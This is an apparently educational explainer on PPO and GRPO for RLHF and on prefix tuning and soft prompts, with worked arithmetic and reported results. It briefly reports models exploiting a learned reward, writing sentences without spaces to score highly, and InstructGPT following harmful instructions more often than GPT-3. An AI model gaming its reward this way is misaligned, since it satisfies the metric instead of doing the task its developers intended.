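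A λ of 0.95 has almost the same effect as a λ of 1 in a three-token answer, but not in a long one. An error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so in a 300-token answer the final score affects the earliest tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions.

PPO could use the raw reward instead of an advantage, but learning would be slower. If every answer scored between 5 and 6, PPO would push up the probability of every sampled token, and only small differences between these large pushes would show which answers were better. Subtracting a prediction of the reward removes the part these pushes have in common. Lambert explains that this leaves the average gradient unchanged because the prediction does not depend on which token the policy picks next.

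PPO trains the value model on the same answers. The target at each token is the old prediction plus the advantage, which gives 0.933, 0.972 and 0.970 in the example. The loss is the squared difference between the value model's prediction and that target. All three old predictions were below their targets, so training raises them.

### Clipped gradient steps

The advantage replaces Ψ, the number in the earlier basic update for how good the outcome was. The simplest algorithm would take one gradient step with these advantages and discard the answers. PPO takes several steps on each batch to get more training out of each answer. After the first step, however, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers.

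To correct for this, the software stores the probability that the policy gave each token at the time of writing and computes the ratio

ρ = π(token now) / π_old(token when written)

This is a different ratio from the one in the KL penalty. The old policy is the policy at the start of the current batch, while the reference model stays the same for the whole run. PPO then maximises, for each token,

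min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the second token in the example had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote the answer, and the first few steps have raised it to 0.13, so the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.372, or 0.483, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.372, or 0.446. PPO takes the smaller, 0.446. The result would be the same at a probability of 0.14 or 0.20, so its slope is zero and the token stops contributing to the gradient for the rest of the batch.

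The clip works in only one direction. If the token's probability had dropped to 0.07, the ratio would be 0.7 and the unclipped term, 0.260, would be the smaller of the two. Its gradient is not zero, so the next step would push the probability back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8, but not if the ratio has risen.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further outside the range, but it doesn't cap the ratio. All tokens share the same weights, so an update driven by other tokens can still move the ratio well outside the range. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the code behind the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, reports ratios from early in training with ε at 0.2, which sets the range at 0.8 to 1.2. The ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.23 with one version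 of Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into steps, and from 0.40 to 1.81 with another.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks and found that some limit on how far the policy moves was essential. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Replacing clipping with a penalty on divergence from the old policy gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74.

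### From one token to every weight

Each active token contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by its advantage and its ratio, and the software sums these contributions over the batch. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the whole network, so the update reaches every kind of weight.

The slopes at the final scores are those of supervised training multiplied by the advantage, with the signs reversed because PPO raises an objective instead of lowering a loss. The second token in the example has a probability of 0.10, so the slope for its own score is 0.90 before multiplying by the advantage and 0.33 after.

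The output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row's gradient is the slope for that token's score times the final vector. Since the softmax gives every token some probability, every row receives a gradient, including the rows for tokens the policy did not generate.

The gradient then passes to the final vector and down through the layers. Each layer adds its result to a running sum, so the gradient reaches every layer directly through that sum, as well as through the layers above. In the feed-forward part, the gradient for the second matrix is the product of the inner activations and the incoming gradient. If the non-linear function sets a unit to zero for this token, the unit's weights receive no gradient from it, though they may receive some from the thousands of other tokens in the batch.

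In attention, the gradient splits. One part goes to the values, in proportion to their attention weights. Another goes to the scores that set those weights. If g is the gradient arriving at the output, the slope for the score of position j is

a_j × g · (v_j − output)

where a_j is its attention weight and v_j its value. A score therefore rises if its value would move the output in a useful direction by more than the current mixture does. In the earlier example, the attention weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the values were 10, 20 and 30, and the output was about 14.2. If a higher output would help, so that g is 1, the slopes for the three scores are −2.83, +1.41 and +1.42. The update shifts attention away from the first position and towards the other two.

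The gradient reaches W_Q and W_K through the attention scores and W_V through the values. The matrix that combines the heads also gets a gradient. Keys and values come from earlier positions, so part of the gradient flows back to those positions, including the prompt, and down to their token embeddings. An embedding gets a gradient by this route only if its token appears in the text. But GPT-2 uses the same table for its embeddings and its output matrix, so every row of that table gets a gradient.

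PPO and prefix training both backpropagate the gradient through the same layers, but PPO updates all the weights in those layers, while prefix training updates only the prefix.

### Details that decide whether a run works

Small choices in the software can determine whether a PPO run succeeds. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 of them from a reproduction of the Reddit summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. The reproduction used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Each run sampled about a million summaries in batches of 512 and trained on each batch four times, for a total of about 7,800 gradient steps.

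An untrained value model gives poor advantages, which push the policy's first updates in poor directions. Huang and colleagues, like Stiennon's group, started the value model as a copy of the reward model, so its initial estimates roughly reflect quality. The earlier code that Hugging Face examined instead set the weights of the value model's output layer to zero, so it initially predicted zero everywhere.

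The reward model learns only from its output at the special token that marks the end of the text, so its outputs at other positions mean little. In one example from Huang and colleagues, almost all of them were negative, some below −6, while the score at the end token was 0.65. An answer without an end token therefore has no valid score. Their software sampled a fixed 53 tokens, cut the text at the first end token, and gave any answer without one a reward of −1. This penalty also discourages long answers, but only if finished answers usually score above −1.

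A related mistake happens earlier, in SFT. Short texts in a batch need filler tokens to bring them to the same length, and many developers use the end marker as filler. The training loss leaves out filler, so it also leaves out the real end marker, and the model never learns to stop.

**Normalising advantages and rewards.** Before the gradient steps, the software subtracts the average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. This keeps the size of the steps steady when the scale of the reward changes, but it also makes the advantages relative. Applied to the three tokens in the example alone, it would turn 0.433, 0.372 and 0.170 into about 0.96, 0.42 and −1.38. The third token did better than expected, yet training would now make it less likely. (Real batches contain thousands of tokens, so a single answer has little effect on the average.)

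Some software also divides the rewards by their standard deviation before computing the advantages. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the summaries became shorter and won fewer comparisons.

**Keeping probabilities reproducible.** Many networks train with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Dropout must be off during PPO, because otherwise the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time, and the ratio is not 1 even before the first update. The sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution, must also be applied when computing the probabilities if it is not 1. Hugging Face found in an informal test that the divergence rose too fast when the probabilities were computed without the sampling temperature.

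The Adam optimiser divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, plus a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. The software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch apply this constant differently, so PyTorch takes larger steps early in training. In Hugging Face's reproduction, switching to PyTorch made clipping about 4.4 times as frequent and the early divergence about six times as large. The effect was stronger in a larger model.

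Even with these details in place, results varied between runs. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-weight model of Huang and colleagues to human reference summaries nearly 80 per cent of the time. Two runs of the smallest model drifted 50 and 85 nats from the reference model and earned a higher total reward than the other runs of that size, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time because they had learned to write whole sentences without spaces. The fault was in the reward, since PPO had optimised the objective it was given.

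### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues made the InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in 2022, with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. About 40 contractors worked as labelers. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website. About 46 per cent of the prompts asked for open-ended writing, 12 per cent were open questions and 11 per cent asked for ideas. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

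For each prompt in the comparison data, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers trained a single reward model with 6 billion weights for all the policies. They found that training one with 175 billion weights could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model.

The PPO stage sampled 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512. The software split each batch into eight parts and used each part for one gradient step, for a total of 4,000 steps. The coefficient β was 0.02. In tests of other values, labelers rated the answers poorly when β was 0 or 2, and the best values were between 0.01 and 0.02. Training the 175-billion-weight model with PPO took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to pretrain it.

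Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of cases, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples before the request. The prompt therefore closed part of the gap without changing any weights. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had not just learned the original group's tastes.

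The researchers also fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78 per cent of cases and to the T0 model in 79 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning had updated GPT-3's weights in both models, so InstructGPT's advantage came from its data and training signal, not from which weights training could change.

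On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in its training data.

PPO made the models worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing pretraining into the PPO stage. For every sampled answer, they also processed eight passages of pretraining text and added the gradient for predicting them, multiplied by 27.8. The InstructGPT models normally include this mixture. The table gives results for the 175-billion-weight models. Only the TruthfulQA prompts included worked examples, which were six questions with answers.

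| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the likely ending (accuracy) | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers (share) | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.689 |

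Some of the losses appeared before reinforcement learning. On DROP, the SFT model had already lost most of what the PPO model lost, whereas in translation most of the drop appeared only with PPO. This comparison is approximate because the PPO runs started from a slightly different SFT model, which had seen some pretraining text. F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers, so a lower score may partly reflect a new style of answering rather than a lost ability.

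In tests with the 1.3-billion-weight model, raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 100 times its normal value did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and the learned reward fell sharply. The scores probably did not recover because the penalty measures drift only on answers to the training prompts, while the changed weights affect every other kind of input too. Adding pretraining text puts some of those other inputs into the objective. This had little effect on labelers' preferences but doubled the training time.

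The largest model still made mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility and the reward model had learned this preference. The model was also more likely than GPT-3 to follow harmful instructions, and its outputs were more toxic when the prompt asked for biased and offensive text.

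### Simpler estimators and GRPO

PPO was designed for policies that start out random and can collapse after one bad step. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF has neither problem. After pretraining and SFT, a model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the gradients are less noisy and large destructive steps are rare.

When PPO's components were tested one at a time, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and removing it either slightly improved the reward or had no effect. Of the values of λ tested, 1 gave the highest reward, and the reward fell steadily as λ decreased. This suggests that the bias from an inaccurate value model did more harm than the reduction in noise did good.

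They therefore treated the whole answer as one action and went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward so far. A variant called RLOO samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline. Neither needs a value model. GPT-4 judged how often the trained models' answers beat the answers in the datasets:

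| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO with four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The ranking is the same in all three columns, but the largest gap should be treated with caution. In the Llama dialogue experiment, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO. The PPO run may have been badly tuned, and a judge may prefer longer answers regardless of quality. The experiments also included no measure of overoptimisation and no check by human judges.

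Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) combines the two approaches. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio but, like RLOO, compares several answers to the same prompt and has no value model. As Lambert sets it out, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the answer receives this same advantage. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer's advantage is 1.73 and the others' is −0.58. If all four answers are correct, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. GRPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty in the loss and not from each token's reward.

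Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If only one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73, but if two are correct, each gets 1. Some researchers regard this as a bias and leave out the division, which makes the advantage the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. Lambert points out a drawback of leaving it out, which is that the model may learn the most from a hard problem it solves only once.

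GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek later used it for its V3 and R1 models. It became especially popular for training on reasoning problems, where developers check the final answer instead of using a reward model, and many drop the KL penalty. GRPO also saves memory because it has no value model.

Clipping can cause trouble in this kind of training because it mainly limits rare tokens, which may include the key steps in a solution. A token with a probability of 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. A later variant, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), computes one length-adjusted ratio for the whole answer, so no single token can drop out of the update on its own.

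By late 2026, PPO with a value model was one of several options and no longer the default. Lambert still describes generalized advantage estimation as the standard way to train a value model in modern systems. A value model is attractive mainly because it gives each token its own advantage. It can also work with a single answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers. Its main weakness is that researchers have not settled on a reliable way to train one from a language model. PPO's clipped objective is used much more widely than its value model because GRPO also uses that objective.

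## How prefix tuning works: trained vectors that a frozen model attends to

Prefix tuning adds trained keys and values to every attention layer of a frozen language model. Input and answer tokens attend to these vectors as they would to earlier text. A written prompt influences the model in the same way.

### From a written prompt to a prefix

Suppose a user puts a 20-token instruction in front of an input. The model looks up an embedding for each token, and every layer computes a key and a value at each of the 20 positions. Later tokens can get information from the instruction only by attending to these keys and values. In a model that reads from left to right, the instruction's keys and values don't depend on anything that comes after it, so the software can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache.

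A soft prompt replaces the 20 token embeddings with 20 vectors that training can set to any values. Those values could equal the embeddings of real tokens, so every written prompt is also a possible soft prompt, but most vectors are not the embedding of any token. The frozen layers compute keys and values from the soft prompt just as they would from words.

Prefix tuning skips that computation and trains the keys and values of every layer directly. Any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, which a developer could get by running the soft prompt through the model and copying the cache. The reverse is not true, because free keys and values can take forms that no input embedding would produce, as Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReasonCACHE*. So for a given number of positions, a soft prompt can reproduce any written prompt, and a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt. The best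 possible fit to the training data therefore never gets worse when moving from written prompts to soft prompts to prefixes, but training may not find that fit, and a better fit may not carry over to new examples.

The second inclusion holds only for models that process text from left to right. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained soft prompts for T5, whose encoder lets every input position attend to every other, including later ones. In such a model, the input can change the soft prompt's intermediate vectors, whereas a prefix's keys and values are the same for every input.

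### Attention with a prefix

With m prefix positions, the output of attention at position i of the text is

output_i = Σ_p a_ip P_V,p + Σ_j a_ij v_j

The first sum runs over the m trained values P_V, and the second runs over the values of the text up to position i. The scores are q_i · P_K,p / √d for the trained keys P_K and q_i · k_j / √d for the keys of the text. A single softmax over all these scores gives the attention weights a, so the weights across both sums add up to one. The prefix needs no queries because the model computes no output at its positions.

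In the earlier attention example, a query scored 2, 1 and 0 against three keys with the values 10, 20 and 30, and the output was about 14.2. Adding one prefix position whose key scores 1 and whose value is 50 changes this output. The exponential of the new score is 2.72, which raises the sum of the exponentials from 11.11 to 13.83. The prefix gets a weight of 0.20, and the weights on the text fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. The output rises to 21.3.

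He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that the result is always a weighted average of two outputs:

new output = (1 − λ) × output without the prefix + λ × output from the prefix alone

Here λ is the total attention weight on the prefix, which is 0.20 in the example. It depends on the query, so the same prefix can affect one token strongly and another hardly at all. If the prefix key's score had been −2 instead of 1, λ would have been 0.01 and the output 14.7. Within one layer, the prefix reduces all the weights on the text in the same proportion, so it can't change how much attention one text token gets relative to another.

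### How the effect reaches later layers

In the first layer, the prefix does not change the queries, keys and values of the text, because the token embeddings are the same. It changes only the output of attention, which the layer adds to the running sum at each position. The next layer then computes its queries, keys and values from the altered sum.

In a one-number version of the example, suppose the running sum at some position is 3 and the next layer's key matrix is the number 0.5. Leaving out the feed-forward part, the sum after attention is 17.2 without the prefix and 24.3 with it. The next layer's key at that position is therefore 8.6 without the prefix and 12.1 with it, although the weight is 0.5 in both cases. That layer also has its own prefix, which changes the sum again.

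The position of the trained vectors also affects performance. Li and Liang compared their prefix with vectors placed between the input and the answer, which can affect how the model writes the answer but not how it processes the input. On a table-to-text test, the prefix scored 69.7 BLEU, while the best version with vectors in the middle scored 67.9.

### Counting the parameters

A prefix has one key vector and one value vector per position in every layer. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a single position takes 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, and 20 positions take about 5.2 million, or 0.08 per cent of the number of weights in a 6.7-billion-weight model. A soft prompt of the same length takes only 20 × 4,096 numbers, 64 times fewer.

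| Method | What it can choose | Size for 20 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 20 tokens from the vocabulary | 20 token choices |
| Soft prompt | 20 vectors at the embedding layer | 81,920 numbers |
| Prefix tuning | 20 keys and 20 values in each of 32 layers | 5,242,880 numbers |

Many recent models have several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which makes a prefix smaller than this formula gives.

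The same arithmetic fits Li and Liang's original prefixes. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so each prefix position takes 49,152 numbers. Their prefix of about 250,000 numbers corresponds to five positions.

### Training by next-token prediction

Prefix tuning usually trains the prefix by next-token prediction on example answers. The frozen model processes each input and its example answer with the prefix in place, and the loss is the same as in SFT. The model does not generate its own answers during training, and there is no reward, reward model, value model or KL penalty.

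Suppose that, in the attention example, raising the output by one unit would lower this loss by one unit. Raising the prefix value by one unit raises the output by the prefix's attention weight, 0.20, so the loss falls by 0.20. Raising the score of the prefix key also lowers the loss, at a rate of 0.20 × (50 − 21.3), or about 6, because it moves attention towards a value above the current average. A training step therefore raises the value and moves the key towards the query. The software adds up these rates over every token that attended to the prefix.

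### The network that generates the prefix during training

Li and Liang found that training the keys and values directly was unstable. The results depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values, and performance was slightly worse. They instead trained a smaller table with one row per prefix position, along with a feed-forward network that turns each row into the keys and values for all layers:

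prefix position p = network(row p)

Each row held 512 numbers for the table-to-text tasks and 800 for summarization. Gradient steps update both the rows and the network. When training ends, the software runs the network once, saves the keys and values it produces, and discards the network and the rows.

The network can be far larger than the prefix. In the 32-layer example, a final matrix that turns 512 numbers into 262,144 would have about 134 million weights, or 26 times as many numbers as the 20-position prefix. A claim that prefix tuning trains 0.1 per cent of a model's parameters is often based only on the parameters kept after training.

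Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* of why this indirect training helps. A prefix position's key determines which tokens attend to it, and its value determines what those tokens receive. With direct training, the key and value are separate vectors and have to be learned separately. When both come from the same row, training one also informs the other.

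They proved a version of this for a simplified model with one attention head. Without the shared source, the error in the estimated prefix may shrink as slowly as 1/log n, where n is the number of training examples, whereas with it the error shrinks at best like √(log n / n). Going from 10,000 examples to a million would reduce 1/log n to two-thirds of its value and √(log n / n) to about an eighth.

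Their experiments agree with the theory. On XSum, a test of summarizing news articles in one sentence, prefix tuning scored 34.36 on ROUGE-L with the network and 29.89 without it. In image classification, the network improved results on 22 of 24 tasks. Using the same vector as both key and value, without the network, also beat training keys and values separately on the five image datasets where they tried it. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the sharing rather than the extra layers.

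The prefix's starting values also matter, mainly when data is scarce. Li and Liang got poor and erratic results when they started the prefix at random, and much better results when they started it from the keys and values of real words. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated ones like "elephant".

### The first results, from 2021

Li and Liang tested prefixes on three table-to-text datasets. E2E describes restaurants, WebNLG covers 14 subject categories, and DART uses tables from Wikipedia and other sources. The scores below are in BLEU.

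| Test | GPT-2 Medium, full fine-tuning | GPT-2 Medium, prefix | GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning | GPT-2 Large, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 68.2 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| WebNLG, all categories | 46.5 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| WebNLG, categories absent from training | 27.7 | 45.6 | 43.1 | 47.7 |
| DART | 46.2 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 46.7 |

Most of the differences are small. The exception is WebNLG with unfamiliar categories, where the prefix scored 17.9 points higher on the medium model. The gap was only 4.6 points on the large model, so the first figure probably exaggerates the advantage. The prefix also scored 2.9 BLEU points higher on average when there were only 50 to 500 training examples. In one case, models fine-tuned on 100 or 200 examples wrote that a coffee shop had a low customer rating when the table listed it as average. The prefix-tuned models did not make this mistake.

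Lengthening the prefix improved results up to about 10 positions for table-to-text and 200 for summarization. Beyond that, training loss kept falling but test scores dropped slightly, a sign of overfitting.

Training vectors only at the embedding layer, as a soft prompt, worked clearly worse than training a prefix. On E2E, the best soft prompt scored 62.2, compared with 69.7 for the prefix, and a soft prompt of a single vector scored 48.1.

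At about the same time, Lester and colleagues at Google found that this weakness of soft prompts depends on model size. They tested versions of T5 with up to 11 billion weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension. Fine-tuning the full model worked much better than a soft prompt on the small versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights the soft prompt matched full fine-tuning. Their standard prompt had 100 vectors, but on the largest model five vectors (20,480 numbers) were enough for good results, and even a single vector did well. They trained the vectors directly, without a network to generate them, and had no trouble with stability.

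The researchers had to change the frozen model before their soft prompts worked reliably. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, and every answer in that training began with a special marker. Full fine-tuning easily removes this pattern, but a soft prompt could not always override it. On many of the tasks, the mid-sized models never produced a valid answer and scored zero. The researchers therefore trained all of T5's weights on ordinary text continuation for another 100,000 steps, about a tenth of the original number, then froze the result and used it with every prompt.

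Soft prompts sometimes transferred to new material better than full tuning did. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, the prompt-tuned model scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, and the fully tuned model scored 54.3. On DROP, which also uses Wikipedia, the fully tuned model scored slightly higher, 68.9 to 67.1.

Soft prompts are hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to each trained vector and found clusters of related words, such as several forms of "technology". But the closest tokens, read in order, did not form an intelligible instruction.

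Later in 2021, He and colleagues showed that the early successes did not extend to harder tasks. On XSum, a prefix of 200 positions scored 35.51 ROUGE-L, compared with 36.83 for full fine-tuning. On English-to-Romanian translation, the scores were 35.6 and 37.3 BLEU. Soft prompts scored much lower, at 30.83 on XSum and 21.0 on translation. A longer prefix did not close the gap with full fine-tuning.

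### ReasonCACHE: prefix tuning for reasoning

In February 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether a prefix could teach a model to reason through difficult problems, a skill that developers usually train by changing weights. They called this use of ordinary prefix tuning ReasonCACHE and compared it with full SFT, LoRA, soft prompts and written examples in the prompt. The trained methods all used the same training signal, next-token prediction on example solutions, but differed in which parameters they trained.

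For the harder tests, Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from OpenThoughts-3, a public collection. They kept only solutions of up to 4,096 tokens and stopped the model's reasoning at the same limit during testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the prefix scored 41.92 per cent, the highest of any method, including LoRA and full SFT. They reported that its accuracy was about 11 per cent higher than SFT's and its answers were 34 per cent shorter. They suggest that the prefix stores guidance which a fine-tuned model has to write out, but they did not test this explanation.

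A score of 41.92 per cent on this test means 83 correct answers. With so few questions, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain. We can be more confident that a prefix can compete with full fine-tuning on this kind of task.

On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the model solved about 13 per cent of the 2024 and 2025 problems both with and without the prefix. SFT and LoRA lowered the score to about 10 per cent, a drop of only about two problems out of 60. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to the 4,096-token limit on the training solutions, which probably excluded the long reasoning that competition problems require. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training on longer solutions.

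For easier mathematics, they trained the older Llama 2 on about 400,000 problems with solutions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The prefix reached 50 per cent accuracy with 59 per cent less training data and 46 per cent fewer parameters than LoRA. It also scored 44.8 percentage points higher than the best prompt with written examples, using a tenth of the computation to answer. Full SFT on a large amount of data still scored higher than the prefix.

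When Gupta and colleagues used a network to generate the prefix, they counted only the finished keys and values as parameters. The reported saving in parameters therefore applies to what a developer has to store, not to how many they trained. In their tests, the network improved accuracy at every prefix size, most of all for small prefixes. The comparison with LoRA may also depend on the settings. All methods used the same learning rate in this experiment, whereas in the OpenThoughts experiment LoRA and the prefix used a rate 100 times that of SFT.

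Soft prompts gave only modest gains in these experiments, although the models had 7 billion weights. The parity that Lester and colleagues found at 11 billion may therefore have depended on the task as well as model size, since SuperGLUE calls for short answers rather than long chains of reasoning. Gupta and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a prefix can add directions to the attention output that LoRA cannot.

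Other recent work is less favourable to prefixes. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix tuning does poorly on newer models and attributes this to the fixed total of attention. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes attention away from it, while a short one has little influence. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) compared prefixes with LoRA adapters of the same size on a benchmark called FuzzyBench. The prefixes gave exactly the right answer in 50.4 per cent of cases, the adapters in 56.5 per cent, and a larger adapter in 65.7 per cent. A separate 4-billion-weight model generated each prefix or adapter from a description of the task, so the result reflects how well a model can learn to generate prefixes as well as what a prefix trained directly on one task can do.

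## What a prefix can and cannot do to the model's attention

Within a single layer, a prefix can take attention away from the text, but it cannot change how the layer divides the remaining attention among the text's tokens. Updating the query and key weights can change this division. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters in a deep model, where each layer works on vectors that earlier layers have already altered.

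### The argument for a limit

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argued that a prefix cannot teach a model a completely new task. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. The score between two tokens of the text depends on their vectors and on the frozen query and key matrices. A prefix in the same layer changes neither.
2. A prefix adds its own terms to the total in the softmax, so every weight on the text shrinks by the same factor.
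3. The prefix's values are the same for every input, so the layer's output moves towards fixed vectors.
4. Some tasks require the tokens of the text to attend to one another in a new pattern.
5. A prefix therefore cannot teach the model those tasks.

The scaling of attention and the shift towards fixed vectors follow from algebra. The conclusion about tasks also depends on the assumption that later layers cannot make up for the restriction.

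For the algebra, let s_ij be the score of text token j for the query at position i, and let s_i0 be the score of a prefix with one position. Without the prefix, the attention weight on token j is

a_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_r e^(s_ir)

With the prefix, it becomes

a′_ij = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_i0) + Σ_r e^(s_ir)) = (1 − λ_i) a_ij

where λ_i is the attention weight on the prefix. The factor 1 − λ_i is the same for every token j, so the ratio between any two weights on the text does not change.

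Suppose a query gives three tokens the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce these weights, because their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1. A prefix with a score of 2.30 adds 10 to the sum of the exponentials, doubling it to 20. The prefix takes half the attention, and the weights on the text fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still gets twice as much attention as the second and six times as much as the third. Full fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and therefore the scores. If the new scores were 0, 1.10 and 1.79, the weights would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which reverses the order.

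A prefix can sometimes imitate such a reversal on one input. If the three values are 10, 20 and 30, the original output is 15 and the reversed weights raise it to 25. A prefix that takes half the attention and has a value of 35 also gives 25. Suppose a second input has the same scores but the values 30, 20 and 10. Its original output is 25, and the reversed weights lower it to 15, but the same prefix raises it to 30. No prefix works for both inputs. The reversal gives the input with the higher original output the lower new one, and a prefix can't do this because it multiplies both original outputs by the same positive number, 1 − λ, and adds the same amount to each.

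Petrov and colleagues checked the algebra on one attention head in the first layer of LLaMA. After they rescaled the attention weights on the text to sum to one, the pattern with a prefix matched the pattern without it.

With several prefix positions, the output can move towards any mixture of several fixed vectors, and the text influences the mixture through its queries. In practice, the mixture may vary little with the text. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-position prefix for GPT-2 on classifying emotions. In the first layer, the split of attention among the ten positions was almost the same for every input, so the prefix added nearly the same vector each time. In the third layer, the attention to three of the positions varied noticeably. They suggested that each trained vector affects both how much attention its position attracts and the direction of the shift, and that these two roles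 compete. This suggestion applies to their version of prefix tuning, in which the frozen matrices compute both the key and the value from one trained vector. The scaling argument also covers prefixes with separate keys and values.

### Sorting and counting in small models

To test whether the limit affects what a model can learn, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. The first had one layer and one attention head, and learned to sort ten digits into ascending order, getting the whole sequence right 91 per cent of the time. They then trained it to sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent, while a prefix of one position reached 0 per cent.

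The attention weights fit the explanation. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, and full fine-tuning reversed this. The prefix could not, and with the prefix in place the model also scored 0 per cent on its old task. (Full fine-tuning also brought the old task down to 0 per cent. Removing the prefix restores the original model, whereas the fully tuned model would need its old weights back.)

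A prefix did much better when the model had already learned the task. The second model had one layer with four heads and was trained on an equal mix of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number and adding two to every number. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one of the tasks raised accuracy on it to between 90 and 98 per cent.

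Petrov and colleagues think that this model's attention part works on all four tasks at once and writes the results in different directions of the residual stream. A fixed shift could then determine which result the feed-forward part uses. This is supported by the attention outputs at the last input position. Without a prefix, they showed no relation to the coming answer, but they formed separate clusters once each task had its own prefix.

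The third model had 40 layers and learned the same four tasks. With a ten-position prefix, it reached 93 per cent accuracy at sorting the numbers and then adding one, a combination it had never seen. The other new task was to replace each number with its count, so that 3, 1, 3, 5 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. With the prefix, the model reached only 1 per cent accuracy on this task, although a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly.

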